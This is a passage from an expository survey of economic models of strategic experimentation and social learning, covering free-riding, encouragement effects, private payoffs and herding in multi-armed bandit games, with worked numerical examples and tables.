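however quickly or slowly they got there. In the example, with a starting belief of one half, the efficient amount is ln(N + 1). The probability that a good arm produces no success in that time is 1/(N + 1).

| Users acting as one | Belief at which they stop | Total exploration | Exploration per user | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
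| 1 | 1/3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 2.40 | 0.24 | 1/11 |
| 100 | 1/102 | 4.62 | 0.05 | 1/101 |

The efficient total amount of exploration grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so each member of a larger group explores less. Because every user gains from early information, it is efficient for all N users to explore full time until the belief reaches the cut-off and then stop. With ten users, this takes about a quarter of a unit of time.

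### What a self-interested user does

Now let each user choose for themselves, and let M be the others' combined rate of exploration. A user who spends a fraction k of their time on the risky arm has an expected payoff of

u = s + M·b + k(b − c).

The middle term is what the user gets for free. The last term shows that the user should explore only when the benefit to themselves exceeds the loss. Keller and colleagues rewrite this condition as

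u > s + M·c(p).

The rewritten version works because a user who expects a high payoff from others' exploration must value information highly, and their own exploration yields the same information. It also shows the temptation to free-ride, since the more the others explore, the higher the expected payoff a user needs before joining in.

The cooperative plan fails this test. With ten users, the group should be just willing to continue exploring at a belief of 1/12. An explorer then gives up 5/6 per unit of time, and each of the ten users gains 1/12. The total gain of 10/12 just covers the loss, but the explorer receives only a tenth of that gain. Keller and colleagues prove that, for this reason, every Markov equilibrium, in which choices depend only on the current shared belief, is inefficient.

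As in the two-round game, no user ever gets less than the solo optimum, and the average never exceeds the cooperative one.

### The symmetric equilibrium

If all users follow the same strategy, then in a Markov equilibrium they divide their time between exploring and waiting when their belief is just above the solo cut-off of 1/3. They cannot all explore full time down to some belief and then stop, because just above the cut-off each user would rather wait if the others all explored, but explore if the others all waited. As in the two-round game, users must be indifferent between the two, and here dividing their time makes them so.

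The game has exactly one symmetric Markov equilibrium. Everyone explores full time at high beliefs, everyone plays safe below the solo cut-off, and in between each user splits their time. In the example, as the belief falls, splitting starts at 0.456 with two users and 0.492 with ten. Users split their time only when they are indifferent between exploring and playing safe, which fixes how much the others explore in total. At a given belief in the mixed range, that total is the same for any N, so adding users makes each of them explore less. Overall exploration also falls, because it is the others' fixed total plus one user's own share.

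| Belief | One user alone | Two users, total | Ten users, total | Ten users acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 10 |

At a belief of 0.4, ten people who can see each other's results explore less in total than one person would alone. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) finds the same pattern in a related model without discounting. Each user explores less as the group grows, and total exploration falls wherever users split their time between options.

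Ten users in the symmetric equilibrium take about 0.72 units of time to bring the belief from one half down to 0.4. That is longer than the 0.41 a lone user takes, and far longer than the 0.04 the same ten take when they act as one. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, prove that the belief never falls to the solo cut-off. Users keep exploring forever at a dwindling rate.

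Total exploration over all that time is still only 0.69, the same as for a lone user, whatever the value of N. Users therefore miss a good arm with probability 1/2, compared with 1/11 for ten cooperating users. The loss can be worse when users start with a lower belief that the arm is good. At 0.2, ten users acting in their own interest never try the arm, whereas ten cooperating users would discover a good one 64% of the time.

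The group's stopping point is exactly that of a lone user. Near the end, the others are hardly exploring, so each user faces nearly the lone user's problem. A user also gains nothing by exploring a little longer to draw the others back in (what economists call the encouragement effect). Only a success can draw them back here, and after a success there is nothing left to learn from them.

These probabilities are for quite impatient users. If μ were 0.1 instead of 1, a lone user would stop at a belief of 1/12 and miss a good arm with probability 1/11, compared with 1/101 for ten users acting as one. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks from 41 percentage points to 8. Free-riding is most damaging when a lone user has reason to give up early but a group does not.

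### Taking turns

Users do better if they do not all behave alike. Keller and colleagues study "simple" equilibria, in which each user is entirely on one arm or the other at any moment. Surprisingly, identical users have no simple equilibrium in which each follows a cut-off, such as one where the first of two users quits early and the other carries on alone to 1/3.

Suppose the two users are Maya and Tom, and that when the belief p is just above 1/3, Maya explores while Tom waits. Tom gets Maya's information without exploring himself, so his expected payoff rises faster with p than hers does. At p = 0.436, he expects 1.127 and she expects 1.055. By the condition above, a user should explore even alongside the other if they expect more than 1 + (1 − 2p), which is also 1.127 at that belief. Just above 0.436, Tom therefore explores whatever Maya does. Maya still expects less than the threshold,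 so she prefers to wait while he explores.

As the belief falls from one half, both explore down to 0.458, Tom explores alone down to 0.436, and Maya explores alone from there to 1/3. Maya explores, stops and starts again, so she is not following a cut-off. Cripps and colleagues explain that Maya is happy to delay the last stretch by waiting because she will have to do it alone, while Tom is willing to explore now to reach that stretch sooner.

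At the starting belief of one half, Tom's expected payoff is 1.190 and Maya's is 1.143. Their average of 1.167 is well above the 1.147 that each gets in the symmetric equilibrium, although Maya does slightly worse than she would there. If they swap roles more often as the belief falls, they split the work more evenly and both are willing to explore full time down to a slightly lower belief. The average can then approach 1.168, so in this example more frequent swaps mainly make the outcome fairer.

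With more than two users, the number of explorers drops one at a time as the belief falls, and the users swap roles along the way. Keller and colleagues prove that any such equilibrium with finitely many swaps has a higher average payoff than the symmetric one wherever users in the symmetric equilibrium would divide their time. Somebody is always exploring full time until the belief reaches 1/3, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium the whole group ends up contributing a little time each. Taking turns speeds up exploration but does not increase the total, because the last explorer faces the same trade-off as a lone user and stops at 1/3.

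### Turns that never end

That argument fails if nobody is ever the last explorer. Keller and colleagues construct equilibria in which users swap roles infinitely often within a finite time, with each turn shorter than the one before. The explorer knows that another user will take over soon, but only if they explore first. If they skip their turn, the belief doesn't change, so the next user, whose choice depends on the belief, doesn't start. The explorer's expected payoff even rises during their own turn, although the lack of success is bad news, because their turn to free-ride is getting closer.

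In this way the users can keep exploring until their belief falls to any level above the cooperative cut-off. Ten users could continue almost to 1/12 instead of stopping at 1/3, which would cut the chance of missing a good arm from 1/2 to nearly 1/11. But because they explore one at a time, getting from 1/3 to 1/12 takes about 1.7 units of time, compared with 0.17 if all ten explored at once. With a discount rate of 1, a delay that long removes much of the value.

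The result also depends on users being able to switch instantly. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, point out that these equilibria have no counterpart if users can change arms only at fixed intervals, however short. When one success is conclusive, no equilibrium of that version has any exploration below the lone user's cut-off. Infinite switching is therefore more useful for showing why the last explorer matters than for predicting what a group would do.

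### What if choices can depend on who did what?

So far, users have responded only to the shared belief, not to one another's conduct. Hörner and colleagues drop that restriction and let users explore less to punish anyone who fails to explore. They find that this affects the two kinds of inefficiency differently.

The stopping point stays at the solo cut-off, a belief of 1/3, because threats to punish free riders do not work near it. If someone succeeds, everyone uses the risky arm forever, whatever anybody did before, so the group can no longer punish a free rider. If nobody succeeds, exploration is about to end anyway. Above the cut-off, threats can work, and if users can revise their choices often enough, they can all explore at practically full intensity until the belief is very close to 1/3.

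The next table shows the average payoff per user for a starting belief of one half. The third row is the highest payoff achievable with finitely many swaps when each user is always on one arm, and the fourth is the limit that Hörner and colleagues identify.

| Arrangement | Two users | Ten users |
|---|---|---|
| Each learns alone | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 1.147 | 1.153 |
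| Taking turns | 1.168 | 1.206 |
| All explore full time, stop at 1/3 | 1.177 | 1.233 |
| Cooperative optimum | 1.192 | 1.358 |

In the symmetric equilibrium, two users keep about a third of the gain from pooling, and ten keep about 12%. Ten users fall short of the cooperative optimum by about 0.20, with 0.12 lost by stopping exploration too early and 0.08 by exploring too slowly. Users who base their choices on past behaviour can recover only the second loss here, although Hörner and colleagues show that such strategies can make exploration fully efficient under some other kinds of news.

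*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* provides similar evidence from a model in which two users take turns choosing an arm. It proves that when payoffs are public, every Nash equilibrium has exactly as many failed tries as a lone user would make before giving up. Past conduct can affect who makes the tries and when, but not how many there are. The paper also explains why cut-offs can fail. If one try is left before the belief drops below the lone user's cut-off, the first user can skip it, knowing that the second will then make it.

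### When a success is not proof

Much of this depends on a single success proving that an arm is good. If a bad arm also succeeds occasionally, but less often than a good one, a success makes users more confident in the arm but leaves something to learn. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) explains that a user who succeeds can then benefit from the exploration that follows, which makes encouragement possible again. The group's stopping point no longer exactly equals the lone user's. Free-riding remains, though, and Hörner and colleagues show that Markov equilibria are still inefficient in a broad class of such models.

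The two alternating users also tend to explore more when they see only each other's choices. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* shows that, in equilibria without randomization where users draw plausible conclusions from unexpected choices, the number of failed tries is more than the efficient number minus two and less than twice the efficient number.

### Users who are not alike

The result that users cannot all follow cut-offs in equilibrium is the most sensitive to the assumption that they are identical. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) study two users who differ in how often a good arm yields a reward, such as a multinational oil company and a small local one with poorer drilling equipment. They prove that both users can follow cut-offs in equilibrium if and only if they differ enough.

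In one of their examples, with s = 1, r = 1.2 and a success worth 2 on average, a good arm produces successes at a rate of 1 for the stronger user and 0.9 for the weaker. This 10% difference is enough for the weaker user to stop exploring at a belief of 0.492 and wait, while the stronger one continues alone down to 0.353. A planner maximizing total payoff would have the weaker user explore down to 0.413 and the stronger one down to 0.286, so both stop too soon.

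Waiting is less attractive to the stronger user, who learns less from watching the weaker one than from exploring. If the gap between them is small, this is not enough to stop the stronger user from waiting. In an example with rates of 1 and 0.985, and more impatient users, the stronger user stops exploring between beliefs of 0.474 and 0.464 and lets the weaker one explore alone.

Das and colleagues find that every Markov equilibrium in their model, with or without cut-offs, still has the same amount of exploration if the weaker user's time is given proportionately less weight. All exploration ends at the stronger user's solo cut-off. Swapping roles more often made exploration faster or left it unchanged when users were identical, but when they are unequal, each swap also replaces some of the stronger user's exploration with slower exploration by the weaker one. Whenever an equilibrium with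 two cut-offs exists, it has the highest total payoff of all Markov equilibria, even though only the stronger user ever explores alone.

Das and colleagues predict from the theory that local oil companies in developing countries should wait for a multinational to strike oil more often than those elsewhere, because the technological gap between local and multinational companies is probably wider there. They do not test this prediction.

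Users can also differ in what they give up by exploring. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) give two users different safe payoffs and again find an equilibrium in cut-offs only when the difference is large enough. The user with the better safe arm explores less. They see this as one reason new technologies often come from start-ups, which have less to lose from trying something uncertain than an established market leader does.

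## Can the presence of others make a user explore more?

In the exponential model, a group stops exploring at the same belief as a lone user, but this result depends on the kind of news the risky arm produces. When news is less decisive, a user who explores a little longer may raise everyone's belief, draw the others back to the risky arm and then learn from what they find. Bolton and Harris named this the encouragement effect in the 1999 paper that also described the free-rider problem. In their account, users explore more now so that other people's information arrives sooner.

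### A noisy stream of payoffs

In Bolton and Harris's model, all users still see each other's choices and payoffs, but the risky arm pays a continuous stream instead of occasional lump sums. Over a short time Δ, it pays its average rate times Δ, plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ√Δ. The average rate is m₁ if the arm is good and m₀ if it is bad, and the safe arm's payoff rate s lies in between. No single payoff reveals the risky arm's type, so users have to infer it from the payoffs accumulated over time.

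The speed of learning depends on ρ = (m₁ − m₀)²/σ², which is large when the two types differ a lot compared with the noise. If K users explore full time, the shared belief p changes over a short time Δ by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation p(1 − p)√(ρKΔ). The belief therefore moves in small steps that are about equally likely to go up or down, whereas in the exponential model it falls gradually until a success makes it jump to 1.

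A user therefore gains from a small change in belief only if a rise helps more than an equal fall hurts, which means that the graph of expected payoff u(p) must curve upwards. With a discount rate of r, the benefit per unit of exploration is

b = ρp²(1 − p)²u″(p)/(2r),

where u″ measures the curvature. The loss is still the safe payoff minus the risky arm's expected payoff.

Hörner and colleagues give a formula for the belief at which N users acting as one should stop. In the noisy case, let μ be the positive solution of μ(μ + 1) = 2r/(Nρ). The cooperative cut-off is then

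μ(s − m₀)/((μ + 1)(m₁ − s) + μ(s − m₀)).

The example from the last section had a safe payoff of 1, a good arm averaging 2, a bad arm paying 0 and a discount rate of 1. Adding noise with σ = 2 gives ρ = 1. For a single user, μ = 1, so the cut-off is 1/3 and the expected payoff from a starting belief of one half is 1.125. Both numbers match the exponential example, which makes it easy to see the effect of adding other users.

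The game again has exactly one symmetric Markov equilibrium, and it has the same form as in the exponential model. The next table gives the solution for the example, with payoffs for a starting belief of one half.

| Users | Belief at which they stop, acting as one | Belief at which they stop, in equilibrium | Cooperative payoff | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
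| 2 | 0.276 | 0.317 | 1.170 | 1.157 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.303 | 1.307 | 1.198 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.298 | 1.5 | 1.218 |

Users now stop exploring at a lower belief when others are present than when alone. Ten users keep 40% of the gain from pooling, compared with 12% in the exponential example, and two users keep 69%, compared with a third.

Free-riding is still strong. At a belief of 0.4, a lone user would explore full time, while ten users together explore at a rate of only 0.35. At 0.32, a lone user has stopped exploring, while the ten continue at a combined rate of less than 0.01. Encouragement widens the range of beliefs at which users explore, but free-riding keeps exploration very low in the added range. Larger groups barely change this. As the group grows, the equilibrium cut-off in this example never falls below about 0.298, while the cooperative cut-off falls towards zero.

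### Two conditions for encouragement

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, by Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady, gives two requirements for encouragement. When a "pioneer" explores at a belief where a lone user would have given up, that exploration must make other users more likely to return to the risky arm later, and what they then do must be valuable to the pioneer.

Both conditions hold with noisy payoffs. If the pioneer's results are good, the belief that the arm is good rises and the others explore more. The arm's type is still uncertain, so the pioneer can use the others' results.

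A conclusive success meets the first condition but not the second. It leaves nothing to learn from the others (see the last section), so the pioneer faces the same problem as a lone user.

The encouragement effect also requires users to be impatient. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, users do not discount future payoffs and receive a small, steady flow of free outside information, so they eventually learn the arm's type whatever they do. The beliefs at which nobody explores are then the same for any number of users, even with noisy payoffs, because a pioneer can only make other people's information arrive sooner, and users who do not discount don't care when it arrives.

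### Successes that are evidence but not proof

In Keller and Rady's model, a bad arm also succeeds occasionally, so a success raises the belief that the arm is good but never to 1. Their examples include occasional breakthroughs in research and development, or one of several crucial proofs in a paper.

Hörner and colleagues give an example with five users in which nearly all the information comes from successes of this kind. A good arm succeeds five times as often as a bad one. A lone user would stop exploring once the believed probability that the arm is good fell to 0.45. The five users stop at 0.40 in the symmetric equilibrium, and would stop at 0.27 if they cooperated. If one user succeeds when the belief has fallen almost to 0.40, the odds that the arm is good rise fivefold and the belief jumps to about 0.77. All five explore full time when the belief is above 0.53, so they do so again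 after this success. There is still a 23% chance that the arm is bad, so the user who succeeded benefits from the other four testing it.

Bolton and Harris showed the encouragement effect only for the symmetric equilibrium of their model. Keller and Rady proved that it occurs in every Markov equilibrium of their own model, meaning that at least one user explores at some beliefs below the cut-off at which a lone user would stop.

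The argument is by contradiction. Suppose every user in a group stopped exploring at the same belief as a lone user. One more try at that belief has the same expected loss for a user in the group as for a lone user, so stopping makes sense only if a success is worth no more in the group. But after a success the others explore too, and seeing their results makes a user better off. A success is therefore worth more in the group, so at least one user would want to continue exploring.

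All these equilibria are still inefficient for the same reason as before. In the symmetric equilibrium, exploration again slows so much that the belief never quite reaches the stopping point.

Taking turns works better when successes are inconclusive than when they are conclusive. For the inconclusive case, Keller and Rady construct equilibria in which users behave as in the symmetric equilibrium while they are optimistic. At lower beliefs, one user at a time explores full time while the rest wait. If users swap roles often enough, all of them do better than in the symmetric equilibrium, including the last to explore. In the exponential example, where successes are conclusive, the last user to explore did slightly worse than in the symmetric equilibrium.

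Keller and Rady show that, at the stopping point, the last explorer's expected payoff after a success must also be at least as high as anyone else's. Otherwise, another user would have a reason to continue after the last explorer quit. With two users, they find that giving the last explorer a larger reward makes exploration continue at more pessimistic beliefs. This raises the average payoff when users are pessimistic but lowers it when they are optimistic.

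### Hiding payoffs until the end

In the models so far, every user sees every failure as it happens. If two users see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs, they can stay optimistic for longer, because each knows only about their own failures. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* by Paul Heidhues, Sven Rady and Philipp Strack (2012) builds on this idea. It has the same title as the 2025 paper on alternating users discussed earlier.

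In one model, two users choose at the same time in each round, and one success proves that the arm is good. The users can also send each other unverifiable messages that don't directly affect payoffs, which economists call cheap talk.

With public payoffs, the number of failed tries is again the same as for a lone user, give or take one. If payoffs are private, the users can do much better by agreeing that both will explore for a fixed number of rounds without saying anything, and then both will report whether they have succeeded. They choose the number of rounds that would be best for the pair if they had to behave alike.

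The reports can be truthful. A user who has succeeded gains nothing by lying, because they will use the risky arm from then on whatever the other does. A user who has failed could claim to have succeeded, but the other would then use the risky arm forever and stop reporting results, so the liar would learn nothing more.

An example shows why neither user quits during the silent rounds. Suppose a good arm succeeds in 20% of rounds and yields an average of 1 per round, a bad arm yields 0, and the safe arm yields 0.6. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the users initially believe the risky arm is good with probability 0.9. A lone user would give up after 13 failures. Two users acting as a team would both explore for eight rounds without a success before giving up, making 16 tries in total.

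By the start of round eight, the two users have made 14 tries. If both had seen all of them fail, their belief would be 0.28. But a user who has seen only their own seven failures still has a belief of 0.65. The risky arm's expected payoff is then also 0.65, above the safe arm's 0.6, so even a user who cared only about the current round would continue. Not sharing results during those rounds also loses nothing, because both users would be on the risky arm whether or not one of them had succeeded.

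This argument needs users who start out optimistic. Heidhues and colleagues also describe a threat that works when users are less optimistic. If one user stops early, the other infers that the first has succeeded, uses the risky arm from then on and says nothing more. The user who stopped can no longer learn from the other, so stopping early leaves them worse off. When rounds are short enough, this threat supports the optimum at any starting belief. But it relies on an odd inference, since someone who had succeeded would have no reason to stop, and Heidhues and colleagues concede that it may not be fully convincing. A later version of the paper adds the condition that the chance of success per round must not be too high.

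### Exploring to look successful

Without messages, users can learn about each other's results only from each other's choices. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) revises the 2025 paper on two users who take turns. A user who has succeeded never goes back to the safe arm, so anyone who stops exploring reveals that all their tries have failed, while anyone who continues may have succeeded. This gives a user who has failed a reason to try again, because the other user may take this as evidence of success and explore too.

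Suppose Maya chooses first in each round and Tom second. The risky arm is either good or bad. A good arm succeeds half the time and averages 1 per try, while a bad arm yields 0. The safe arm yields 0.6, and each round counts half as much as the one before. Both users initially believe the risky arm is good with probability 0.56, and a lone user would stop trying it if that probability fell below 0.5.

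Maya tries the arm and fails. If Tom could see her result, his belief would fall to 0.39 and he would not try the arm, so there would be one try in total. Because he sees only that she tried, his belief stays at 0.56. He knows that her next choice will reveal her result, which makes his own try less valuable. But he expects to earn 0.064 per round more than the safe payoff if he tries the arm now and 0.056 more if he waits, so he tries it.

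If Tom fails too, Maya has not seen his result when she decides whether to go on, so her belief is 0.39. If she tries again, Tom will conclude that she succeeded and will also try again, so she can get information from two tries while making only one. Renault and colleagues call the lowest belief at which this is worthwhile the encouragement cut-off. It is 0.48 in this example. Maya's belief is below that, so she stops, and then Tom stops too.

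Hiding the payoffs raises the number of failed tries from one to two. If the pair starts at 0.56, the efficient number is one, so they explore too much. If they start at 0.58, the equilibrium is still two failed tries, but the efficient number is also two, so they explore the right amount.

Renault and colleagues prove that hiding payoffs never reduces the number of failed tries in any Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if the arm is bad, exploration eventually stops. Users can't keep each other exploring forever by taking persistence as a sign of success. If one user keeps trying whatever happens, their choices stop carrying information, and the other eventually quits because of their own failures.

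The earlier limits of E − 2 and 2E failed tries, where E is the efficient number, apply only to equilibria without randomization in which users start above the lone user's cut-off and treat a return to the safe arm as proof of failure.

- The lower limit holds because users do not all stop until their beliefs are below the encouragement cut-off. That cut-off is slightly above the efficient one, but two more failures are always enough to get from one to the other.
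- The upper limit holds because each user's belief falls at least as fast as their own failures imply. No user makes more than E tries before reaching the encouragement cut-off, so two users make at most 2E.

With more than two users, the upper limit is E times the number of users. The factor of two cannot be lowered, since Renault and colleagues find cases that come arbitrarily close to it.

The 2025 version of *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* described exploration as "always higher" when payoffs are private and "at least socially optimal" in equilibria without randomization. The revision describes it as never lower than with public payoffs and never significantly below the optimum. This is more accurate because the proven lower limit allows a shortfall of two tries.

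A larger gap is that such equilibria do not always exist. When users are very patient, none exists for some starting beliefs unless a good arm succeeds almost every time. Users then have to randomize, and the limits no longer apply. In one case that Renault and colleagues work out, the number of failed tries is one, two or three, depending on chance. The efficient number is two, and public payoffs would lead to one.

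Private information can also encourage exploration when payoffs are public. In Dong (2016), *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information*, one of two users starts out better informed about the risky arm. As the public results become discouraging, the informed user's continued exploration is a favorable sign about the arm, so the other user keeps exploring too. The informed user expects this and so has a reason to continue.

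### When exploration creates new options

In every model so far, users can do no better than a good risky arm, whose payoff is fixed in advance. This limits how much encouragement can achieve. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, notes that in Bolton and Harris's symmetric equilibrium, as the number of users grows, each user's exploration shrinks to zero at every belief where the risky arm looks worse than the safe one.

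Li studies a problem in which quality has no fixed upper limit. Technologies are arranged along a line that users extend by exploring, and everyone can use whatever anyone discovers. Each new technology may be slightly better or worse than its neighbour, so quality follows a random path along the line. At each moment, users divide their time between extending the line, which yields no reward, and using the best technology found so far.

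The decision to explore depends on the gap between the best technology so far and the latest one. A new record may be near when the gap is small, but would take a long run of improvements when it is large. Users acting as one explore full time while the gap is below a fixed cut-off, which is higher for larger groups.

When users choose for themselves, every Markov equilibrium has an encouragement effect, in which at least one user explores at a gap where a lone user would have given up, hoping that a good result will bring the others back. No user free-rides all the time, because a user who never explored would do better to restart the search at the point where everyone else had stopped.

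Each discovery also becomes the starting point for the next. When others explore, each user can expect better technologies sooner and so has a stronger reason to explore. As the group grows, this effect can outweigh free-riding, but only if users are patient enough and the payoff from cooperating would grow without limit as more users joined. In that case, the range of technologies that the group eventually explores also grows without limit, although users still explore more slowly than they should.

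This result is about shared inventions, so it does not apply directly to users who choose among a fixed set of routes or restaurants.

### What favours waiting and what favours exploring?

The next table compares the models in which users choose for themselves. For public payoffs, it covers Markov equilibria. Hörner and colleagues show that noisy payoffs can support fully efficient exploration if users can also respond to each other's past choices.

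| News and visibility | When users stop exploring |
|---|---|
| One success is proof, and everyone sees all payoffs | At the same belief as a lone user |
| Payoffs are noisy or successes are inconclusive, and everyone sees them | Later than a lone user, but too early for the group |
| The same, but users do not discount the future | At a belief that does not depend on the number of users |
| One success is proof, and users see only choices | After at least as many failures as a lone user, and sometimes after too many |
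| The same, but users can also talk | At the optimum, in the best equilibrium, if they start out optimistic enough |
| Discoveries add new options for everyone | Later than a lone user, and much later in some large, patient groups |

Users have the most reason to wait for others to explore when a single result would settle the question and everyone would see it at once, as when a company drills for oil next to its rivals. They have more reason to explore when results accumulate slowly, because a good early result can lead others to help with the remaining exploration.

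Users benefit from seeing each other's successes quickly, but if they also see every failure immediately, they all become pessimistic together. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, the best arrangement is to share all results, but only after everyone has finished exploring.

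## Do users who each act only once learn as a group?

The users in the last three sections choose repeatedly, so each can benefit from what they learn by exploring. Someone who books a hotel in a city they will visit only once has no later choice there to improve. They read the reviews, pick the hotel that looks best and leave a review of their own. A long line of such visitors could produce a lot of information, but none has a reason to try a hotel that looks worse.

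### Getting stuck on the worse arm

Suppose hotel A satisfies 60% of its guests and hotel B satisfies 50%. Each starts with one review, and every new visitor picks the hotel with the higher share of good reviews. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, A's first review is bad and B's is good. A's share is then 0, while B's always stays above 0 because of its first review, so every later visitor picks B. If both first reviews are bad, visitors pick at random until one of them has a good stay, and everyone after that picks the same hotel. That hotel is B in another 9% of all cases, so the crowd settles permanently on the worse hotel at least 29% of the time.

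At first, adding early reviews only slowly lowers the risk that users settle on the worse hotel. With ten reviews for each hotel, the chance that all of A's are bad is only about 1 in 10,000, but users will also avoid A if its average starts a little low and B's stays above it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that if two arms are close in quality and each starts with N reviews, the probability that nobody ever picks the better one is at least of order 1/√N. Quadrupling N therefore only halves this lower bound. The bound falls quickly only once N is well above 1/Δ², where Δ is the better arm's lead (100 reviews per hotel for a lead of 0.1), because the early reviews are then enough to tell the arms apart.

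The square root comes from the worse arm. The chance that its running average never falls more than d below its true value is roughly proportional to d. The better arm's early average is often about 1/√N too low, so d is also about 1/√N.

A second result gives an explicit lower bound on the chance that nobody ever tries one of two hotels. Suppose visitors know how quality varies among hotels like these, and on that basis expect A to satisfy 70% of guests and B 50%. Each review changes their estimate of A's lead, but on average the estimate stays at 0.2. Nobody tries B until the estimated lead falls to zero or below, and the lead can never exceed 1. If the estimate stayed positive with probability below 20%, its average would be below 0.2. So with probability at least 20%, nobody ever tries B. This does no harm if B is worse, but if B could be much better than A, whatever A's quality, the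 crowd's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

The true probability can be much higher than this lower bound. In the two-round example, the safe arm gives 0.6 and the risky arm averages 0.5, so the bound is 10%. But the safe arm's payoff is already known, so choosing it reveals nothing new, and one-time users would never try the risky arm, even though it is good half the time.

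Not everyone judges reviews by the plain average, so Banihashem and colleagues also let each user value an arm anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the arm's number of reviews and η is a fixed limit. This covers optimists, pessimists, people who give recent reviews more weight and people who choose partly at random. The crowd can still fail, with probability at least of order e^(−cη) for some constant c. Optimism makes failure rarer but prevents it only if η grows with the logarithm of the number of users, as in the UCB rule. Pessimists do about as badly as users who go by the average.

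However, the group can still learn if only a fraction q of users are optimistic enough. They try the better arm until its reviews are reliable, and everyone else then follows. The regret from this exploration is of order η/(qΔ), so it is about 20 times larger when one user in twenty is optimistic than when all are, but it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users. If the optimists are only moderately optimistic, some chance of failure remains.

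Users whose needs vary enough can also escape the trap, as discussed earlier, but here everyone wants the same thing. Platforms can also steer some users towards neglected arms (see the later section).

### A few choices each

Many people make several choices in a row. Someone might try a few prompts on an AI system and share the results, or shop in the same marketplace several times. Such people have some reason to explore on their first choice, and their small efforts might add up across the group.

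Suppose one arm is known to succeed 55% of the time, and the other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The unknown arm's expected success rate is initially 50%, so users with one choice never try it. A user with two choices tries it first, because doing so gives 1.108 successes on average, compared with 1.10 from choosing the known arm twice.

Suppose the unknown arm actually succeeds 80% of the time. The first try fails with probability 20%, and the estimate drops to 1/3. Even a success would then raise it only to 1/2, still below 0.55, so no later user with two choices has a reason to try the arm again. If the first try succeeds and the second fails, which happens 16% of the time, the estimate is 1/2 and the next user gives up too. The users as a group abandon a much better arm at least 36% of the time, compared with 100% for users who choose once.

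In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) prove that this kind of failure is typical. In their model, each user makes m choices, sees all earlier results and follows the plan that is best for those m choices. For any m, there is a positive probability that users try the better arm only a limited number of times, however many users arrive. The group's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of users.

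A user with m choices tries a doubtful arm only if m − 1 more successes could make it look better than the alternative. In the example, a user with ten choices would give up after at most eight failures in a row, because nine successes would then raise the estimate to only 0.53. An arm that succeeds 80% of the time starts with eight failures about once in 390,000 cases. The lower bound that Banihashem and colleagues prove also shrinks exponentially with m. Users would probably give up well before eight failures, which would make the actual risk higher. How that risk changes with m is an open question.

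The result holds if users care about the sum of their payoffs. It also holds if they care only about their best payoff, like someone who generates several images and keeps one, or only about their worst, like a driver using an autopilot who wants no crashes. More generally, it holds for any way of valuing the payoffs that ignores their order. With two choices, it holds even if order matters. For example, if the first choice is a free trial and only the second counts, a user still has no reason to use the trial on an arm they would not pick afterwards.

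Banihashem and colleagues describe two cases in which the group does learn. In the first, each arm always gives the same payoff, and each user gets two tries and keeps the better result. The first user tries both arms, and everyone then knows which is better. In the second, users must use all their tries, care only about their best or worst result, and break ties at random. A user who wants one success and gets it on the first try doesn't care what happens next, so they choose at random for their remaining tries, which provides information about both arms. This second result fails if users can stop and each try takes even slight effort, because they will stop as soon as they have what they want.

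### Seeing choices but not results

Often people can see what others chose but not how it turned out. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the classic model of this in 1992. Suppose diners choose between two restaurants one after another. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time and sees which restaurant earlier diners chose. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third should follow them even if their own tip points the other way, because two tips outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so no further tips affect anyone's choice. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third diner is in the same position as the first. The crowd ends up at the worse restaurant 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of the time.

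This failure happens because the diners' choices stop revealing the tips they received. Unlike in the hotel example, they do not need to explore, since tips arrive whatever anyone chooses.

Users might do better if they chose repeatedly and kept receiving new information. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) studies users in a network who, in every period, each receive a private signal, see what their neighbours chose in the previous period, and choose again. The same action is always best for everyone. A user learns at rate r if their chance of choosing wrongly in period t shrinks roughly like e^(−rt).

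Suppose there are two possible states of the world and each signal is right 75% of the time. A user alone learns at a rate of 0.144, so a tenfold reduction in mistakes takes about 16 periods. If n users could see each other's signals, each would learn n times as fast. But if they see only each other's choices, at least one user learns at a rate of at most 0.549, regardless of the number of users or the shape of the network. Four users who share their signals learn faster, at 0.576.

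The ceiling arises because each choice should both be right and tell others something about the user's signals. Call the two possible states red and blue. If the true state is blue, each correct signal multiplies the odds of blue by three and each wrong one divides them by three, so the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.549 per period. If the true state is red, a user's signals can still look like a typical blue record, with a probability of about e^(−0.549t) after t periods. To make mistakes less often than that, users who see everyone choosing red must stick with red even when their own signals look like a typical blue record. But then, if the state is blue and everyone happens to start on red, they may all keep choosing red forever.

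Brandl's proof covers every possible way for users to behave, including rules imposed by a planner who wants everyone to learn, so selfishness is not the cause. A planner can let some users learn faster, but only by making others learn more slowly or not at all. For example, half the users could always act on their latest signal and never learn, while the other half watch them and learn very quickly.

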